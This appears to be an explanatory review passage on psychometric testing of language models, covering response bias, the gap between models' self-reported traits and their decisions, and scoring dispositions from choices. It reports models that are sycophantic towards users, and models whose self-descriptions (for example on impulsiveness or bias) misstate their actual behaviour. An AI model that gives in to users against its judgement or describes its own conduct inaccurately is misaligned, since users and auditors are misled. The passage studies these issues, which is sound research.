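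The researchers are also concerned that a chatbot might be better at manipulating users if it adapted its personality to each of them, since earlier research found that messages persuade people more when they match the recipient's personality. The preprint shows that prompts can change a model's apparent personality, but it does not test whether this makes users easier to persuade. A regulator concerned about manipulation would do better to measure a chatbot's effect on users directly than to infer it from an extraversion score.

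An auditor using the questionnaire as an early warning would give it to a model in its normal state and predict from the score how the model will treat users. The study did not test that prediction, because every model in its writing task had instructions to display a certain level of some trait. The study also gives no level of agreeableness below which a model becomes dangerous, so an auditor would have no basis for a pass mark. The newest model tested was the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the study's coefficients may not hold for models released since, so an auditor would have to repeat the validation for each new model.

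The shaping experiment may be more useful to an auditor than the questionnaire alone. Suppose a company sells a companion chatbot for teenagers and claims that it stays kind whatever the user types. An auditor could leave the company's instructions in place, add user messages that push for increasing levels of cruelty, and record how far the chatbot's behaviour shifts. In the study, a large shift is a success because it shows that the model can follow the prompt, but for this product a small shift would be better. The auditor would still need to judge actual conversations as well as the chatbot's ratings of itself.

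There is no obvious public record of a regulator, auditor or developer using the test to decide whether to release a model, though companies don't always disclose which tests they run. It seems to have mainly influenced research so far. Two of the test's co-authors worked with a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, on *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (Fitz, Romero and colleagues, 2025), which examined how Big Five prompts affect results on capability and safety benchmarks. Personality scores have also begun to appear in arguments about how to govern AI, according to *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026), which questions whether human questionnaires apply to models. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, examined real conversations instead of a questionnaire when it studied how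 Claude's behaviour varies between languages, according to Digital Trends' *New study finds chatbots exhibit different personality traits across languages*.

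## Whether questionnaire scores describe a model and predict its behaviour

An auditor who gives a chatbot a personality questionnaire wants to know about the chatbot that users will meet. The Cambridge study offers little evidence on that, because every model in it was playing a character set by the prompt. Other researchers have since run four experiments, mostly on models in their ordinary state, to test whether a model's self-report (what it says about itself) reflects a stable trait and whether it predicts what the model does.

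### Self-reported traits and behaviour in tasks

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 instruction-tuned models the short Big Five questionnaire and another on self-regulation, the ability to control oneself and pursue goals. The models then did tasks adapted from psychological experiments. To measure risk-taking, the researchers asked each model how many of 32 cards to turn over, after telling it that good cards earn points and bad ones lose them. To measure sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user's opinion, they had it answer a moral dilemma and then showed it the same dilemma with a user's opposing view. Other tasks measured implicit bias by the words a model associated with different social groups, and honesty by how well its confidence matched its accuracy and whether it kept that confidence on review.

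Han and colleagues used research on people to predict the direction of the association for most pairs of trait and task. Agreeable people tend to conform more, for example, and people with good self-control take fewer risks. The researchers ran each model under 27 combinations of system prompt, temperature (a setting for how random the output is) and repetition. About 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant, compared with about 5% expected by chance at the usual threshold, so the scores were probably related to behaviour on the tasks. But only 52% of the significant associations ran in the direction found in people, and chance would give 50%. An auditor who knew that a model had scored high on agreeableness would therefore not have known whether to expect more sycophancy or less.

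The largest models did somewhat better. Their associations, whether or not they were statistically significant, were in the same direction as in humans 68% of the time for GPT-4o and 82% of the time for Alibaba's Qwen3 235B. Only the Qwen result was clearly above chance.

Han and colleagues also told the models to be agreeable, using three versions of a persona (a description of a character to play). They then calculated how well a model's scores predicted whether it had received the persona. In one comparison, the coefficient for self-reported agreeableness was 3.95, so a score one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds that the model had the persona by about 50. The coefficient for sycophancy was 0.03, which leaves the odds almost unchanged. Across the three versions, the sycophancy coefficient ranged from −0.05 to 0.32, and some of these results were significant, so the persona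 may have had a small effect on behaviour. A persona for self-regulation raised self-reported self-regulation but had no significant effect on risk-taking.

### Response bias

Han and colleagues compared the questionnaire scores with behaviour. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, looked at where the scores come from. They suspected response bias, a tendency to choose one end of the scale, or one labelled option, whatever the question says. Their formula for a single answer is:

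x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here x is the answer, m is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a scale of 1 to 5) and θ is the respondent's true level of the trait. For a forward-worded item such as "I worry about things", where agreement indicates neuroticism, k is +1. For a reversed item such as "I keep my cool", k is −1. The response bias b pushes all answers in the same direction, and ε is random noise. Leaving out the noise, two respondents might answer a neuroticism questionnaire as follows:

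| Respondent | Trait (θ) | Bias (b) | Answer to forward items | Answer to reversed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.8 | 0 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Second | 3.0 | 0.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

The first respondent is fairly neurotic, while the second is average but prefers high numbers. A questionnaire with only forward-worded items scores both at 3.8. Reversed items help separate trait from bias. Half the difference between the two answers is the trait's distance from the midpoint, which is (3.8 − 2.2) ÷ 2 = 0.8 for the first respondent and 0 for the second. Half their sum, minus the midpoint, is the bias, which is 0 for the first and 0.8 for the second.

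The same idea shows what makes a whole group of respondents differ. If they differ mainly in the trait, those with high averages on forward items will have low averages on reversed ones, and the correlation between the two averages will be negative. If they differ mainly in bias, both averages rise and fall together. With enough items for the noise to average out, the correlation is

r = (variance of b − variance of θ) ÷ (variance of b + variance of θ)

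and the share of the variation that comes from bias is (1 + r) ÷ 2.

Meyer and colleagues gave 56 instruction-tuned models the 300-item questionnaire that the Cambridge team had used, and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. For neuroticism, r was −0.82 among the people and 0.68 among the models, so bias accounted for 9% of the variation between people and 84% of the variation between models. Across all five traits, bias accounted for 9% to 16% of the variation between people and 81% to 90% between models. Five of the models answered every item with the same number. Without them, the range for models would still be about 78% to 87%.

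The percentages mostly describe fairly small models, since 46 of the 56 were open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The other ten were proprietary, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.4. Their forward and reversed averages also correlated positively, but less strongly, and ten models are too few for a separate estimate. On a common scale covering personality and risk questionnaires, the average bias was 0.23 for proprietary models, 0.48 for open ones and 0.09 for the average person. A regulator would mainly be concerned with the proprietary models, for which the problem is smaller but still present.

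Response bias can also make a questionnaire look reliable. If a model prefers high numbers, its answers to forward-worded items will all be high and seem to reflect one underlying trait. Meyer and colleagues checked 29 instruments, 24 of them on attitudes to risk. On those with few or no reversed items, the models' answers had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.85 to 0.96, which psychologists would normally consider good. On instruments with equal numbers of forward and reversed items, consistency fell to about zero, and one alpha was −0.52. The share of reversed items correlated at −0.95 with the models' apparent consistency, compared with −0.41 for people.

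Gambling tasks had the same flaw. If the risky bet is always option B, a model biased towards the letter B will appear risk-seeking.

A developer could exploit this bias by choosing which items to include. Suppose a model is average on neuroticism (θ = 3) but prefers low numbers (b = −0.8). It answers 2.2 to forward-worded items, which makes it look calm. It also answers 2.2 to reversed items, but the usual rescoring turns this into 6 − 2.2 = 3.8, which makes it look anxious. A regulator could prevent this by requiring equal numbers of both kinds, so that the biases cancel out and the model scores (2.2 + 3.8) ÷ 2 = 3. But with the bias removed, the models in the study clustered near the midpoint of every trait, so a fair questionnaire might find little difference between them.

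The cause of the bias is unclear. Some models leaned towards high numbers and others towards low ones, so it isn't simply a habit of agreeing with everything, which training to be helpful might produce. Negations in the reversed items don't explain it either, since the correlations barely changed when the researchers left those items out. Within one type of questionnaire, each model's bias was stable in size and direction, so an auditor would not discover it by repeating the test.

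### A questionnaire written for language models

Both experiments used questionnaires written for people, so the poor results might be due to the questions. Questions about enjoying parties or losing one's temper don't apply to a chatbot. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) instead wrote 300 items about things that language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. The 25 models, from 17 developers, answered every item 30 times.

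Contreras grouped the items by how the models answered them and kept 100 items, which formed five scales. Responsiveness covers adapting to the user and engaging with the request, deference covers staying within the request and withholding judgement, and guardedness covers caution and refusals. Boldness covers being original and opinionated, and verbosity covers adding preambles, disclaimers and offers of further help.

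This instrument did well on the usual internal checks. All five scales had alphas of at least 0.93, and the models' scores in different runs correlated at 0.965 or more. These runs all date from one period, though, so they don't show how stable the scores are over time. But the scores depended on the form of the question. Contreras wrote both statements to rate and scenarios with four possible responses. The models' rankings on statements and scenarios about the same tendencies were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07.

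To compare the scores with behaviour, Contreras gave each model 20 everyday requests, five times each, which produced 2,500 responses. A group of 151 people rated 300 of them. Three LLM judges (language models that score other models' output) rated all 2,500, and none rated a model from its own developer.

| Scale | Questionnaire and human ratings | Questionnaire and LLM judges | Human ratings and LLM judges |
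|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

The average correlation between the questionnaire and the human ratings was 0.09, with a 95% range from −0.07 to 0.18. Noise in the human ratings lowers correlations, but Contreras calculated that values of 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the scale, were still possible. The result for guardedness is the most telling, because people and LLM judges largely agreed on which models were cautious, so the models did differ, yet their self-descriptions did not predict the difference. Llama 4 Maverick, for instance, described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but human raters placed it well above average.

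Verbosity may be an exception. Its correlation of 0.40 has a 95% range from −0.18 to 0.70, and Contreras estimates that confirming it would take about 50 models. Self-reported verbosity also barely correlated with the number of words a model wrote (0.12), so it may reflect unwanted additions more than length. Boldness and verbosity have few reversed items, so response bias may account for part of their high reliability.

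The behavioural test was fairly small, with 20 requests and 906 human ratings, and a larger test might find somewhat stronger relationships. Still, counts that did not depend on anyone's judgement, such as the number of disclaimers, gave much the same results.

### LLM judges that agree with self-reports

The questionnaire's responsiveness scores correlated at 0.53 with LLM judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's ratings. Human raters are slow and expensive, so an auditor might check a questionnaire against LLM judges alone. Here, that auditor would have mistaken the 0.53 correlation for decent evidence of criterion validity. Checking the judges against people would not have exposed the problem, because their ratings agreed fairly well.

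If all three measures reflected only one common trait, the correlation between the questionnaire scores and the people's ratings should be at least the product of the other two correlations, 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.31, but it was 0.18. This suggests that the questionnaire scores and the judges' ratings both reflect something that the people's ratings do not, perhaps an idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like. Response length, formatting and exclamation marks did not explain the agreement between the questionnaire and the judges.

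Contreras calls the pattern suggestive but not established. With 25 models, the shortfall could be due to chance, and the difference between 0.53 and 0.18 was only just significant (p = 0.04) in a test that did not correct for the other comparisons. The pattern also does not appear on the other four scales. Still, the usual precaution of checking that several LLM judges agree would not detect an error they all share. An auditor would be prudent to have people rate at least a sample of the same responses and to compare the questionnaire with those ratings directly.

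### Questions about one specific behaviour

Several members of Han's team returned to the problem in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026). They argue that they and other researchers had expected too much of the Big Five in earlier experiments. Even in people, a broad trait rarely correlates above 0.20 with a specific behaviour, whereas the stated intention to do a specific thing correlates at about 0.47 with doing it. The earlier experiments had also put the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations, so a model had no record of what it had said about itself.

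The new experiment used 11 models and similar tasks. The researchers based their questions on the Theory of Planned Behavior, which holds that people's intention to do something depends on their attitude to it, the expectations they feel from others and their sense of control over it. They asked, for example, whether a model intended to flip cards carefully in this card game, rather than whether it was cautious in general. They asked about two opposite or alternative policies in each task, such as avoiding losses and seeking gains, across 27 combinations of settings, which gave about 54 observations per model and task.

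When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the average correlation between self-report and behaviour was 0.25, or 0.40 without the implicit-bias task. For the Big Five, the correlation was no higher than 0.07 on the other three tasks. Putting the questions and the task in separate conversations changed the results much more for some tasks than for others. The table uses the question type that worked best for each task. Its last two columns show how closely a model's answers and behaviour in one type of session matched those in the other.

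| Task | Correlation, same conversation | Correlation, separate conversations | Consistency of answers | Consistency of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

The sycophancy questions seem to have changed the behaviour they were supposed to predict. Several models almost never gave in to the user after answering questions about independent judgement, but the same models gave in 75% to 100% of the time in a fresh conversation. An auditor who ran the test straight after the questionnaire could therefore certify a model as independent even though it would give in to its users, whose conversations do not start with the questionnaire.

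Even the correlation of 0.47 within one conversation is doubtful. Kocielnik and colleagues also compared each model's answers under the two policies, which removes the effect of its general answering habits, such as a preference for high numbers. The sycophancy correlation fell to −0.02. The risk-taking correlation rose from 0.22 to 0.46, so the risk-taking questions did seem to measure something beyond response bias.

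Honesty held up best across separate conversations, but mainly because of three models. Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.3 70B had correlations of 0.86 to 0.97, while seven of the others had 0.15 or less. Across all tasks combined, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B still had a clearly positive correlation. An auditor would have to test a new model's behaviour to know whether it resembled those two, and the questionnaire was supposed to make that testing unnecessary.

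The researchers left implicit bias out of the figure of 0.40 because they had expected it to behave differently, since the task measures automatic associations and the theory covers deliberate actions. In people, stated attitudes and automatic associations usually have a weak positive relationship, though it can turn negative when someone tries hard to suppress a bias. In the models, a stronger stated intention to avoid bias went with more stereotyped associations, and this was stable between conversations. This pattern could seriously mislead an auditor who took the answers at face value. It is also hard to correct for, because it was very strong in the two Claude models and weak or absent in three others.

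Giving the models personas made their answers more consistent between conversations in 75% of the combinations of model and task, but it did not restore the link between answers and behaviour in any model that had lost it. The correlation for honesty fell from 0.53 to 0.38. A company that gives its chatbot a distinctive character may therefore make the chatbot's self-description more consistent without a corresponding change in its behaviour.

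Specific questions may still be useful where testing behaviour takes a lot of time or resources, for instance if a model has to work on a task for hours. An auditor could first establish that one model's answers predict its behaviour in separate conversations, and then use the questions as a quick check between full tests. The experiment does not show how long the answers would continue to predict behaviour.

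### Whether human tests apply to models at all

Sühr, Salaudeen and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, object to giving models human tests at all. They compare this to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the robot has no pulse, so the number can't mean what it would for a person.

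The technical part of their argument starts from how psychologists build a questionnaire. They keep an item if people's answers to it rise and fall with the trait, which they describe with the equation

X = α + λξ + ε

where X is the answer, ξ is the trait, α is a constant and ε is noise. The loading λ says how much the answer changes with the trait. If λ is 0.8 for "I am outgoing", a person who is one point more extraverted will on average answer 0.8 points higher. Psychologists estimate λ from samples of people. If its value for language models is 0, the answer contains no information about a model's extraversion, even if the model gives a perfectly sensible number.

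A test can therefore be used on a new group only if it has measurement invariance, which means that two respondents with the same level of the trait have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. Without it, a score of 3.8 may mean different things for a chatbot and a person. Sühr and colleagues add that researchers can't assume invariance between two language models either, since developers train them on different data. Invariance between models is more directly relevant to regulation, because a rule for chatbots would involve comparing them with one another.

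They also warn against being impressed by scores that look human. On one widely used test, people's average scores range from 2.89 for negative emotionality to 3.66 for agreeableness. If half the items are reverse-scored, a model that answers "strongly agree" to everything scores (5 + 1) ÷ 2 = 3, which is close to a human average. The five models in Meyer's experiment that gave the same answer to every item would therefore have received unremarkable scores.

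The Cambridge researchers checked the questionnaires again for every model rather than assuming that tests validated on people would also be valid for models. A regulator also does not need measurement invariance between people and models. If a low agreeableness score reliably predicted that a chatbot would insult its users, the regulator could use the score even if nothing in the chatbot resembled human agreeableness. But the regulator would need evidence that the scores predict behaviour, and the experiments described above mostly failed to find any.

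Some theories about people seem to apply in part to models. Kocielnik and colleagues found that models' answers about their attitudes, sense of control and sense of others' expectations were all related to their stated intentions, in the same order of strength as in people. But these are relationships between answers, and models are trained on a great deal of text by people whose attitudes and intentions match. The relationships therefore don't show that a model's answers mean the same thing as a person's.

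As a remedy, Sühr and colleagues call for tests built around the ways in which models actually differ. Contreras wrote such a questionnaire, but it did not predict behaviour any better. Replacing the human traits was evidently not enough while researchers still asked the model about itself. However, Sühr and colleagues did not limit AI-specific tests to questionnaires. They point out that researchers can alter a model's training or reorder its answer options and observe the effect, which would be difficult or impossible with people. Researchers could also infer what a model prefers from many of its choices.

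Meyer and colleagues do not conclude that language models lack dispositions. The questionnaires may be flawed, or models may have few stable traits beyond those their developers train into them, and the experiment can't show which.

### Characters played by one model and differences between models

The Cambridge study found high reliability, while Meyer and colleagues, using the same 300 items, found mostly bias. These results need not conflict, because the Cambridge team compared characters played by one model, whereas Meyer and colleagues treated each model as a single respondent. Sühr and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on whether a model should count as an individual or a population.

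A questionnaire can accurately measure differences between the characters one model plays but measure differences between models badly. Suppose a model has a response bias of 0.8 whichever character it plays. If it plays a shy character with an extraversion of 2 and a sociable one with an extraversion of 4, it will answer forward-worded items with 2.8 and 4.8. Both scores are too high, but the 2-point difference between them is correct. If two models are both average (θ = 3) but have biases of 0.8 and −0.5, they will score 3.8 and 2.5, and the whole 1.3-point difference comes from bias. Whether a model's bias stays the same across characters is uncertain, because Meyer and colleagues tested the models only in their default state.

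Prompted characters can also differ far more from one another than models do in their default state. The same amount of bias may therefore barely affect comparisons between characters but outweigh differences in the trait when default models are compared.

Meyer and colleagues want researchers to re-examine the reliability figures in earlier studies, including the Cambridge one. Re-examination will probably confirm the Cambridge figures for the best models. The study's 300-item questionnaire has nearly equal numbers of forward and reversed items for each trait, so response bias lowers alpha. GPT-4o could hardly have reached an alpha of 0.95 unless its answers followed the content of the items. Some base models had negative alphas, as one would expect if they mostly chose answers towards one end of the scale.

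The evidence on behaviour can be reconciled in a similar way. In the Cambridge writing task, a model could succeed by following the instruction to write in character. In Han's sycophancy task, the model had a persona with instructions to be agreeable, but none to show this when a user disagreed about a moral dilemma. Models seem to be good at expressing a described personality in text but much less consistent in applying it to decisions. A regulator worried about a chatbot that gives in to users' delusions needs evidence about the chatbot's decisions.

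Real differences between models may still exist, and questionnaires may sometimes detect them. In the experiment by Kocielnik and colleagues, models with higher neuroticism scores took fewer risks on average, as more neurotic people do. But this was one of eight comparisons, with only 11 models, and another was significant in the opposite direction to the one expected. For now, a regulator wanting to rank chatbots by agreeableness would have to show that the ranking stays the same when the items are reversed, and that it matches how people rate the chatbots' actual conversations.

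## Measuring dispositions from choices instead of self-descriptions

Chatbots' self-descriptions mostly fail to predict their behaviour, so an auditor may learn more by giving them decisions to make and inferring their dispositions from the choices. Scoring these choices is harder than marking an exam. Someone who gets better at algebra has a better chance on every algebra question, but a financial assistant that becomes more cautious first avoids foolish gambles and then starts to turn down good investments. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) proposes a scoring model that allows for failures from both too little and too much of a disposition such as caution.

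### A curve that falls on both sides

For capabilities, test designers often use the two-parameter logistic model, in which the probability of a correct answer is

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the respondent's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and the slope a sets how sharply the probability rises around that difficulty. The probability never falls as θ increases. For an item with difficulty 1 and slope 1, it is 0.12 at θ = −1, 0.50 at θ = 1 and 0.88 at θ = 3.

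Now consider a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The options are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average, so the second is best. A very cautious respondent takes the $10, and a reckless one tries for the $500. On a scale where positive numbers mean risk aversion, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give this item an acceptable band from −3 to 1. Their formula for a band with lower edge L and upper edge U is

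P = σ(a′(θ − L)) × σ(a′(U − θ)) ÷ σ(a′r)²

where r = (U − L) ÷ 2 is half the width of the band and a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1 is an adjusted slope. The first factor falls when the respondent has too little of the disposition, and the second falls when it has too much. Dividing by σ(a′r)² makes the probability exactly 1 in the middle of the band, however narrow the band is. The adjusted slope makes the curve steeper for narrow bands, which keeps the probability close to 0.5 at the edges.

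For the band from −3 to 1 with a slope of 1, r is 2, a′ is about 1.65 and σ(a′r)² is about 0.93.

| Position (θ) | First factor | Second factor | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.964 | 0.964 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.993 | 0.839 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.500 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.161 | 0.17 |

The curve is symmetrical, so the probability is also 0.54 at −3 and 0.17 at −4. If U is infinitely high, the second factor is always 1 and the formula becomes the ordinary capability curve.

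One answer provides little information about a model's position, but several items with different bands narrow it down. Suppose a model answers the item above correctly and one with a band from −1 to 3 incorrectly. At θ = −2, the first result has a probability of 0.90 and the second 0.83, for a joint probability of about 0.74. At θ = 0, the joint probability is about 0.09, so −2 is a much better estimate. With hundreds of items, a computer searches for the position that makes the whole pattern of answers most probable.

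Such an estimate is not automatically comparable between models. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the conditions for ability scores, and these apply here too. The items must measure the intended number of dimensions, the answers must be independent of one another given θ, the response curve must fit the data, and the items must work the same way for different groups of respondents.

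### Twelve models with prompted dispositions

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tried the method on four dispositions: risk aversion, extraversion, an artificial preference for red over blue, and ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to give opinions on matters one knows nothing about. For each, a rubric described levels from −3 to 3, and the researchers used generative AI to produce about 350 multiple-choice questions. The questions were easy enough that mistakes should come from bias rather than lack of ability.

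OpenAI's GPT-4.1 set the band for each question. It started at 0 and moved outwards one level at a time, judging whether a respondent at that level would still choose the unbiased option more often than not. One question offers a researcher a guaranteed $500, a guaranteed $400 or a 75.2% chance of $515. GPT-4.1 gave it a band from −1 to 3, so only a respondent with a strong taste for risk should get it wrong.

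Ten open models from six families, along with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, answered the questions both without a system prompt and under seven prompts, one for each level from −3 to 3. At level 2 of risk aversion, for example, the instruction was to prefer the safer option unless the risky one was worth more than twice as much on average or the safe one meant a significant loss.

In 37 of the 48 combinations of model and disposition, the level in the prompt and the estimated position correlated at 0.9 or higher. Eight of the 11 weaker results were for extraversion. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues interpret some of these as resistance to the prompt, including GPT-4o's correlation of 0.60, but their detailed figures suggest that GPT-4o's result comes from one imprecise estimate. Its estimated position rose steadily from −1.94 to 2.30 as the prompts went from −2 to 3. But when the prompt asked for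 extreme introversion (−3), the estimate was 1.44, on the extraverted side, with a standard error of 1.96. Without that estimate, the correlation would be 0.99.

A possible cause is that the scoring records only whether each answer is right. A language model that gets nearly everything wrong could be far too introverted or far too extraverted, because the probability of a right answer is low at both extremes. The wrong options it chose would often show which extreme it is at. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* describes a statistical model by Bock from 1972 that uses this information by giving each possible answer its own parameters.

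Auditors would care most about the models' positions without a prompt, but these estimates are the least convincing. On risk aversion, the bands explained almost none of the pattern in the unprompted models' right and wrong answers, with a measure of fit below 0.1 for ten of the 12 models. That could mean that most models have no strong bias and make mistakes for other reasons. But GPT-4o received an estimate of −1.34 with a standard error of 0.02, which looks like a precise finding of risk-seeking even though the fit was slightly below zero. Llama 3.2, a small model, scored −2.79 without a prompt and 1.33 when a prompt told it to have no preference.

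### Prediction on other tasks

The researchers also tested whether dispositions help predict success on questions they had not written for the purpose. They used 360 questions, each with a passage of text. For half of them, the passage did not contain the answer and the model was supposed to say so, which a model high in ultracrepidarianism should find difficult. For each model, they trained a program called an assessor to predict which questions it would get right. One version used ratings of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge that a question demands. Other versions also used the question's band for ultracrepidarianism, or its bands for all four dispositions.

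The table gives the average accuracy on the same kind of index as in the polygraph studies (0.5 is guessing).

| Level of ultracrepidarianism in the prompt | Capabilities only | With ultracrepidarianism | With all four dispositions |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.686 | 0.703 | 0.689 |
| 0 | 0.673 | 0.689 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.670 | 0.689 | 0.689 |

These averages differ slightly from the paper's separate results for nine models, but adding ultracrepidarianism improves accuracy by about 0.02 on either set of figures. Accuracy improved in 18 of the 27 combinations of model and prompt.

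When the assessor had trained on questions from all six existing benchmarks, which included civil service and law school admission exams, adding the bands for three dispositions raised the index by only 0.0015, a gain that could easily be chance. When it had to predict results on a benchmark it had not seen, the average gain was 0.019, and the index rose for ten of 12 models (p = 0.007). This gain is also small, but unfamiliar tasks are where an auditor would most need it.

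The band seems useful. Replacing each band with its midpoint lowered accuracy on the 360 questions by 0.009 to 0.017. A midpoint of 0 can mean either that only an unbiased respondent will succeed or that the disposition makes no difference, and the width of the band shows which is the case.

However, these results do not show that a model's score predicts its behaviour, because the assessor used the bands, which describe the questions, rather than the model's estimated position. A direct test would estimate a model's position from the first set of questions and use it to predict the model's answers to the second set. The abstract's claim that dispositions estimated on one benchmark predict behaviour on others goes further than this experiment supports.

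### A battery of 28 dispositions

Several members of the team have since extended the method with other researchers. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026), released in October, provides rubrics and questions for 28 dispositions. Two concern survival (risk aversion and the discounting of later rewards), four are needs, such as the need for power, and five are the Big Five personality traits. Another seven, including cooperativeness and narcissism, concern influence over others, and ten are values, such as tradition and security.

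The battery has 8,376 items. Conformity has the fewest, with 48, and 14 dispositions have the most, with 420 each. GPT-4o wrote the items, mostly about high-risk situations such as financial advice or cybersecurity. Each item is meant to separate two neighbouring levels of a disposition, and GPT-4o recorded which two it was aiming for. GPT-5.1 then read each item with the rubric and judged which two levels it separated, without seeing GPT-4o's record.

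The two bands had the same edges for 30.5% of the items and were within one level at both edges for 83.2%. Exact agreement was 62.1% for cooperativeness and 6.2% for psychopathy. Exact agreement was also below 9% for bands with an edge at 0, which belong to the items meant to separate an unbiased system from a mildly biased one. The battery would therefore be least dependable for setting a regulatory limit on mild bias.

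Agreement between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 is also weak evidence of validity, because both used the same rubrics. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth for the bands. They report no human ratings to compare with GPT-5.1's, and they have not used the battery to estimate the position of any AI system. The battery therefore still lacks evidence that its scores are stable, agree with other measures of the same disposition, or predict behaviour. For instance, it distinguishes the need for power from power as a value, but whether these are separate dispositions in AI systems is an open question. The battery would be at about the letter-of-intent stage in the FDA's programme for patient questionnaires.

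### Advice in everyday dilemmas

In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) compared models' choices with those of people. They turned 155 questionnaire statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness into scenarios in which a user asks for advice and has two courses of action. Three people checked each scenario, and ten others chose the better action in each of the 2,262 scenarios that all three accepted.

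The researchers then asked 25 models for advice 20 times per scenario, instructing them to commit to one action. The models answered in their own words, and an LLM judge recorded which action each answer recommended. In one scenario, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten people advised waiting, but Grok 4 advised booking.

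Where at least eight of the ten people agreed, some of the strongest models still recommended the opposite action in 15% to 20% of scenarios. Smaller models did worse, and were often barely better than chance on the less clear-cut of these scenarios. Some of the disagreement may arise because only ten people judged each scenario. If the wider public were evenly split on a dilemma, eight or more of ten people would still agree about 11% of the time. This makes the exact failure rate uncertain, though it can't explain Grok 4's advice about Iceland.

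Even when people were evenly divided, a single model gave the same advice more than 91% of the time on average, and single answers from ten different models agreed at least 83% of the time. A user who consults a second chatbot is therefore likely to get the same advice.

The scenarios also provided a check on self-reports. All 25 models said they tended not to give impulsive advice, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time in scenarios where people disagreed. But advice is only one kind of behaviour, and a model that tells a user to book an impulsive trip may still be careful when it manages the user's money itself.

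### Decision tasks checked on people

*ActTraitBench* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) first checked whether its tasks measured the intended traits in people. Each task asks for a number from 0 to 99, such as how many points to allocate, and a short explanation. GPT-5.4 converts the number and explanation into a trait score from 1 to 5. The researchers kept a task only if people's scores on it correlated significantly with their answers to a Big Five questionnaire. They rewrote and retested the tasks that failed, and after three rounds 11 tasks had passed.

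In samples of 47 or 94 people, the correlations ranged from 0.21 for trust to 0.54 for productiveness. These figures are probably too high, because repeated revision gives weak tasks several chances to pass by luck. Yang and colleagues recommend checking the results on new participants. All the participants answered in Chinese and came from a fairly uniform group.

Of the 14 models tested, 13 described themselves as less neurotic than their decisions suggested. GLM-5 rated itself 1.08 on neuroticism but scored 3.39 on the tasks, whereas people averaged 2.82 in their self-ratings and 2.89 on the tasks. When the researchers assigned personas with a target score of 2 or 4 on a trait, 12 of the 14 models came closer to the target in the questionnaire than in their decisions. DeepSeek V4 Pro missed the target by an average of 0.12 in its self-reports and 0.55 in its decisions.

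This is compatible with the high correlations in the experiment by Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, where prompts moved choices very reliably. Their risk prompt contained a rule for choosing between a safe option and a risky one, and the questions then offered such choices. A persona, by contrast, leaves the model to work out what, say, a conscientious character would do in a particular situation. Asking models to name their assigned traits, decide which ones mattered and plan accordingly narrowed the gap between self-reports and decisions in 12 of 13 models.

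### Who sets the acceptable band

In the $10, $30 and $500 example, the right answer is the option worth most on average. That is reasonable for a company making thousands of small bets, but a tenant who needs exactly $10 for tonight's rent would be right to take the certain money. The band depends on a view of what the respondent should want. In this method, the people who wrote the rubric supply that view, and GPT-4.1 only applies it.

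Taubenfeld and colleagues compared models' advice with that of ten people. In one scenario, a manager who fears layoffs asks whether to admit this to an equally frightened team. Nine of the ten people advised hiding it, while Claude Sonnet 4 recommended admitting it. Treating the majority's answer as correct would mean marking Claude's candour as a fault. The researchers do not claim that models should copy the distribution of human opinion, and they leave open what a model should do when people disagree.

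Each item has a band of positions that lead to success on that question, but a regulator would also have to set a legal band of positions that are acceptable for the system as a whole. This range might be narrow for a chatbot that advises pensioners on their savings and wide for one that writes adventure stories. Psychologists could estimate how much harm follows from a given position, but the limit would remain a political choice, as it is for blood alcohol.

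### How scoring errors accumulate

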